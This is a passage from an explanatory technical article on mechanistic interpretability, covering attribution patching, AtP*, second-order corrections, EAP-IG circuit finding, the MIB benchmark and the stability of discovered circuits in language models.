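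The recalculation for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. Doing it naively for the keys would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square by noticing that when one score changes, the other weights stay in the same proportion to each other.

The other fix, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and these two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90 percent too low.

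GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 22 × 0.1)/23 = 0.53, which is still too low but about five times the original estimate.

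Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three neurons that GradDrop corrected most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have caused its error, perhaps two indirect paths that cancelled each other.

Path averaging addresses saturation because it includes gradients from the steep part of the curve, but it has no equivalent of GradDrop. More accurate gradients would shrink the error in each of the opposing effects. The method still adds those effects, however, so the remaining error can be large compared with a small total.

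### Tests on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored either individual neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, separately at every token. They used one pair of prompts about which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, one IOI pair, and one pair of unrelated snippets of web text. They also used a set of 120 IOI pairs and a set of 100 pairs that tested the choice between "a" and "an".

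The AtP* paper evaluates the estimates by their cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. A researcher ranks all components by estimated effect and patches them one at a time from the top until those K have been found. The count includes the passes used to compute the estimates. A perfect ranking would need K patches, but a single important component far down the list can add thousands.

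Plain attribution patching needed less compute than every alternative tested, including patching in random order, patching random subsets and searching block by block. Integrated Gradients was not tested. AtP* was better at finding the last few components that plain attribution patching had ranked too low. On the Barcelona pair in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop looked worse on average compute because of its extra backward passes, and it helped less on the larger sets, where cancellation on one pair of prompts tended not to recur on the others. The estimates were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated snippets, so they do not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

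In these tests, Kramár and colleagues checked the ranking of components but not how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. AtP* also did notably worse on the IOI set when they copied clean activations into the corrupted run, as Nanda had done, and they could not explain why.

The direction of patching matters even when the patching is exact. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that can each produce the answer alone. Corrupting one in the clean run has no effect, because the other still works, whereas restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back. When both components are needed, the results are reversed. A perfect estimate of patching into the clean run would therefore give low scores to both neurons in pairs like Chen and colleagues' degenerate knowledge neurons.

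AtP* can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical test to limit how important the missed ones could be. They set aside the top-ranked components (1,024 in their example) and repeatedly patched random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compared the average effect of the subsets that contained it with the average effect of those that did not. They used these differences to calculate a bound, for instance that with 99 percent confidence no remaining component has an effect above a certain size. The test assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so strong interactions would distort the result.

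They recommended AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For larger sets of prompts, they recommended the softmax repair alone for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. They were less sure that gradients would work for whole layers, and suggested ordinary patching there.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component, which AtP* does not address. They compared the curvature (how fast the gradient changes) of a neuron's own activation function with that of the model's output as a function of the neuron. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750 percent.

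Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

Estimate = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The program differentiates the product g·δ to get Hδ without building H. The procedure takes about three times as long as attribution patching. For large patches, a multi-step version splits δ into K equal parts and recomputes both terms at the start of each part.

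In the sigmoid example, the one-step correction changes the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10, still far from the true effect of −0.88, because a flat part of the curve has little curvature as well as little slope. With five steps, the corrected estimate is −0.92. Using ten plain gradients takes the same number of backward passes and gives −0.83, an error of about the same size.

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

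| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

They compared the last two methods on nine tasks. Seven were statistical ties, and the second-order correction did better on the other two. They left out Integrated Gradients on the larger models because they estimated it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. But they were moving one head at a time, which takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt on Llama. Patching each of the 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes and gives the exact effect of each.

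The remaining errors are also puzzling. When one head is moved at a time, Integrated Gradients should get closer to the true effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia-410M the error rose from 17.3 percent with 10 steps to 18.5 percent with 35. On the factual task in Gemma, the two methods came very close to each other, yet both were about 40 percent off.

One possible explanation is that the program moved the heads together. Zhang and Wang describe computing the second-order correction for all heads at once, which brings in interactions between them. If the output is ab and both a and b go from 0 to 1, patching a alone changes nothing, since b is still 0. The batched correction assigns ½ to a, as does Integrated Gradients when a and b move together. If so, part of the measured "error" is the difference between changing the heads together and patching one alone.

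The correction recovered some components that attribution patching had missed. In GPT-2 Small, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect on the IOI task but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated the effect at 0.17 instead of 0.77. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also treat a large correction, relative to the original estimate, as a warning sign. For this head the ratio was 1.32, above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged components were that far off.

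They reported an error of 1.0 percent for their correction and 2.9 percent for AtP* on Pythia-410M's attention heads. But they had to write their own version of AtP*, which drops gradients from components whose activations cross into a different region, whereas Kramár and colleagues' original drops them one layer at a time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the original performs.

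A few real patches can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patched 256 neurons per layer, including a sample spread across the ranking, and used the sample's median error to correct the estimate for every unpatched neuron. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same compute to patch the top-ranked neurons.

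Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. When Zhang and colleagues learned a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts, the error in the estimates of the heads' average effects on factual questions fell by 75 to 79 percent. Learning these corrections is worthwhile only in analyses of a few thousand prompts or more. The single-prompt correction takes less computation, but it adds the same number to every unpatched neuron's estimate. It therefore improves the estimated sizes without changing how unpatched neurons rank by signed score.

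## EAP-IG: finding circuits with averaged gradients

Attribution patching can show that two components matter, but not whether one feeds into the other. To find out, researchers score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. They keep the most important edges as a circuit, a small part of the model that should produce the behaviour by itself. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks but 32,491 edges, because every component takes input from all earlier ones, and each head does so separately for its queries, keys and values. Patching the edges one at a time would take 32,491 forward passes per prompt.

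Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects with the same amount of computation as ordinary attribution patching. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) credit Nanda with EAP in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They replaced its single gradient with an average of gradients, as in Integrated Gradients, and called the result EAP-IG.

### Scoring edges and building a circuit

Suppose an edge runs from component u to component v. Let z_u be u's output on the clean prompt and z′_u its output on the corrupted one. The EAP score is

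(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where L is the loss (the metric with its sign reversed) and ∇_v L is its gradient with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. Since v's input is the sum of the earlier components' outputs, corrupting the edge changes that input by z′_u − z_u. The gradient converts this into an estimated change in loss, and one gradient serves every edge that ends at v.

Like ordinary attribution patching, EAP fails when the loss is flat at the clean prompt. The extreme case is a loss based on KL divergence, which measures how much the patched model's predictions differ from the original model's. On the clean prompt the predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, the gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

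EAP-IG avoids this by also taking gradients between the two prompts. The full procedure is:

1. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m = 5 steps, so that the blends are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent clean.
2. Run the model forward and backward on each blend, and record the gradient at every component's input.
3. For each edge, average the five gradients at v and multiply the result by z′_u − z_u.
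4. Build the circuit backwards from the model's output. At each step, consider the edges that lead into a component already in the circuit, and add the one with the largest absolute score. Stop at n edges.
5. Delete any component that has no incoming or no outgoing edges, and repeat until none are left.
6. Run the model on the clean prompts, but let every edge outside the circuit carry its activation from the corrupted prompt.

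The last step measures faithfulness, which Hanna and colleagues define as

(circuit's score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

where all three scores are values of the metric. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 performs as well as the whole model, and one with a faithfulness of 0 does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. Step 4 uses absolute scores because edges that work against the right answer are also part of how the model behaves.

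### How it differs from conductance

The embeddings move in a straight line, as in the original method, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. The activations inside the model generally do not. Conductance follows them along their actual curve. For an edge, with M as the metric and α running from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), it would be

∫₀¹ ∇_v M · (dz_u/dα) dα

EAP-IG instead multiplies the average gradient by the total change in z_u. With enough steps, the two agree if z_u changes at a constant rate, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose an embedding x goes from 0 to 1, a component outputs u = x², and the model outputs u². The output rises by 1, and the whole change passes through u, so the conductance of u is 1. The gradient with respect to u is 2u, or 2x², which averages ⅔ along the path. Since u changes by 1 in total, its EAP-IG score is ⅔.

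EAP-IG therefore does not guarantee completeness, except for the edges that leave the embeddings. The embeddings do move linearly, so with enough steps the scores of those edges add up to the difference in the metric between the two prompts. Losing completeness elsewhere does limited harm, because building a circuit requires only a good ranking of the edges.

Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed a variant that blends the components' outputs instead of the embeddings. Each output then moves in a straight line, so the method is Integrated Gradients applied to a hidden layer. Only components that run in parallel, such as the heads of one attention block, can share a pass, so the number of passes grows with the model's depth. Hanna and colleagues found that this variant did about as well as EAP-IG. A third version, in software by Joseph Miller and colleagues, moves all the components' outputs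 at once. EAP-IG outperformed it on every task except IOI.

### Tests on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching of every edge on GPT-2 Small. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the model's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

| Task | Example prompt | EAP-IG compared with EAP |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave … to" | No gain; both level off near 0.6 |
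| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Little difference; both pass 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | About 0.1 better in small circuits |
| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" | At least 0.2 better at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | Much better; EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" | Much better, and the gap grows with size |

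On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits included so many heads with no incoming edges that pruning deleted the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits entirely. EAP also scored the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block too low, although a faithful circuit needs that edge. Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable at that block. EAP-IG passes several blends of the embeddings through the block, so averaging plausibly helps most there.

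Exact patching was clearly better on IOI, where its circuits quickly passed 0.8, but it lost this lead when the researchers scored edges by KL divergence instead of the difference between the two names' scores. EAP-IG did better on hypernymy. With KL divergence, it found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, which exact patching never did. Hanna and colleagues were wary of this result, because a circuit can also perform well by leaving out heads that hurt the model's performance.

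They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B with 100 examples per task and without exact patching. Wherever the two methods differed noticeably, EAP-IG was better. They saw no more complete failures like the one on subject–verb agreement, but they did not test very small circuits.

### Why averaging helps

EAP-IG does not seem to work by estimating patching effects more accurately than EAP. Its errors were not consistently smaller, and the difference between the methods was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the true effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but when Hanna and colleagues ranked all the edges, EAP's order was closer to the true one. EAP-IG's ranking was better only at picking out roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most because nearly all the others are irrelevant to the task.

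EAP-IG also needs very few gradients. Results were similar for any number of steps from 3 to 50, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended 20 to 300. Hanna and colleagues suggested two possible reasons: finding circuits may not require an accurate integral, and two similar prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black baseline image.

At Nanda's suggestion, they also tried averaging two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. This did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. EAP-IG with two steps did worse, although it also uses two gradients. This is probably because it takes them at the halfway point and the clean end, so the average leans towards the clean prompt. If the gradient rose steadily from 0 at the corrupted end to 1 at the clean end, the true average would be 0.5. Averaging the two endpoints would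 give that value, while EAP-IG would give 0.75 with two steps and 0.6 with five.

Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore seems to come from including gradients from the corrupted side, and little from following the path closely. This would not hold for an attention weight saturated at both ends of the path.

### Overlap and faithfulness

Earlier studies judged circuit-finding methods by how much their circuits overlapped with those researchers had found by hand. EAP did well on that test, but the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90 percent of the components in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task had a faithfulness of 0.51.

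Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on other tasks. Across all pairs, overlap in components correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), mainly because circuits with almost no overlap fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. For pairs between these extremes, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The capital–country and hypernymy circuits had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components as a fraction of all components in either circuit). The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital–country, but the capital–country circuit had only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference.

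### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing such methods on newer models and harder tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. They measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and compute two scores. CMD is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. CPR is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful edges may do better than the whole model.

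Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG was the best method on average on both scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list results for 11 combinations of model and task, which average out as follows:

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.075 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG (blended embeddings) | 0.068 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG (blended activations, after Marks et al.) | 0.095 | 1.30 |

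Random circuits have an average CMD of 0.72, so all three methods do well on that score. EAP-IG's small lead over EAP comes from IOI on Qwen-2.5, where its CMD was 0.02 and EAP's was 0.15. Without that case, EAP's average is slightly better. EAP-IG's advantage in CPR is much larger and appears in every combination. Averaging gradients therefore clearly helps to find edges that support the right answer, but there is only weak evidence that the resulting circuits better reproduce the model's overall behaviour.

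Exact patching again did not give the best result in every case. Its CMD on IOI was the best in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but was 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it was so slow. They also pointed out that it measures the effect of corrupting one edge at a time, whereas a faithfulness test corrupts most of the model's edges together. EAP-IG's path changes the whole prompt at once, so its scores partly reflect joint changes. This may be why it can find good circuits despite estimating single-edge effects poorly.

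In the shared task, a competition based on MIB, teams mostly improved the steps before or after scoring. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. They started the pruning from EAP-IG's scores. Across three model-task pairs, the average CPR rose from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03.

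Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues noticed that some edges had positive EAP-IG scores on some samples and negative scores on others. They recomputed the scores on resampled data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric. RelP has since ranked first on the benchmark.

### Do the circuits stay the same?

The unstable signs point to a wider problem, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Even when they patched every edge in GPT-2 Small exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. They did not report this comparison for EAP-IG.

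Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 random resamples of the prompts and built a new EAP-IG circuit from each. The edge overlap between two of these circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

The circuit also depended on the choice of method. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit from the endpoint-averaging method had 9 edges and the most typical circuit across seven settings had 6, but they shared only one. These circuits were far smaller than the ones Hanna and colleagues built, and nearly all of them disagreed with the full model on about 69 percent of prompts. Their low overlap is therefore weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour.

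A circuit can also be stable without being very informative about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG on six tasks in five models. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10 percent for at least half of the prompts. They then did the same with individual neurons.

| | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
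| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts, but removing the circuit for one task, such as addition, damaged performance on other tasks about as much as on that task. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but changed greatly from prompt to prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks, which probably do work that every task needs.

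However, Li and Subramani selected components rather than edges, and two tasks could use the same components but connect them differently. In Hanna and colleagues' circuits, different tasks overlapped by at least 0.25 in components but often by only 0.05 to 0.15 in edges. Edge circuits may therefore be more task-specific than Li and Subramani's results suggest, but their paper did not test this.

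The attribution method made a large difference here too. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Alternatives to the straight path

EAP-GP, a newer variant, replaces the straight path with one that follows the model's gradients to avoid saturated regions. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested both methods on IOI in a version of GPT-2 Small with some further training. The area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP. A negative area means many of the circuits did worse than the fully corrupted model. But Elimadi had no public code to work from, used one shared path where the original method uses one per component, and could not rule out a bug. The paper therefore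 offers no general conclusion about EAP-GP.

In the same experiment, an EAP-IG circuit of 1,000 edges was enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, but reaching 0.95 took 16,000 edges, about half of those in the model.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis, which scores components without an integration path or corrupted prompts. The method takes 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, averaging over the paraphrases to reduce variation due to wording. Within each layer, it then finds the directions that the examples' gradients share and ranks heads and feed-forward weights by how much they contribute to those directions.

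On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the method ranked attention heads about as well as EAP-IG or better. On IOI, the top ten heads from both methods all belonged to the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand. Good corrupted prompts are hard to write, and the choice of prompts affects which circuit a method finds, so not needing them is an advantage. But both models are very small, and the method does not score edges, so it cannot replace EAP-IG for finding which components feed into which.
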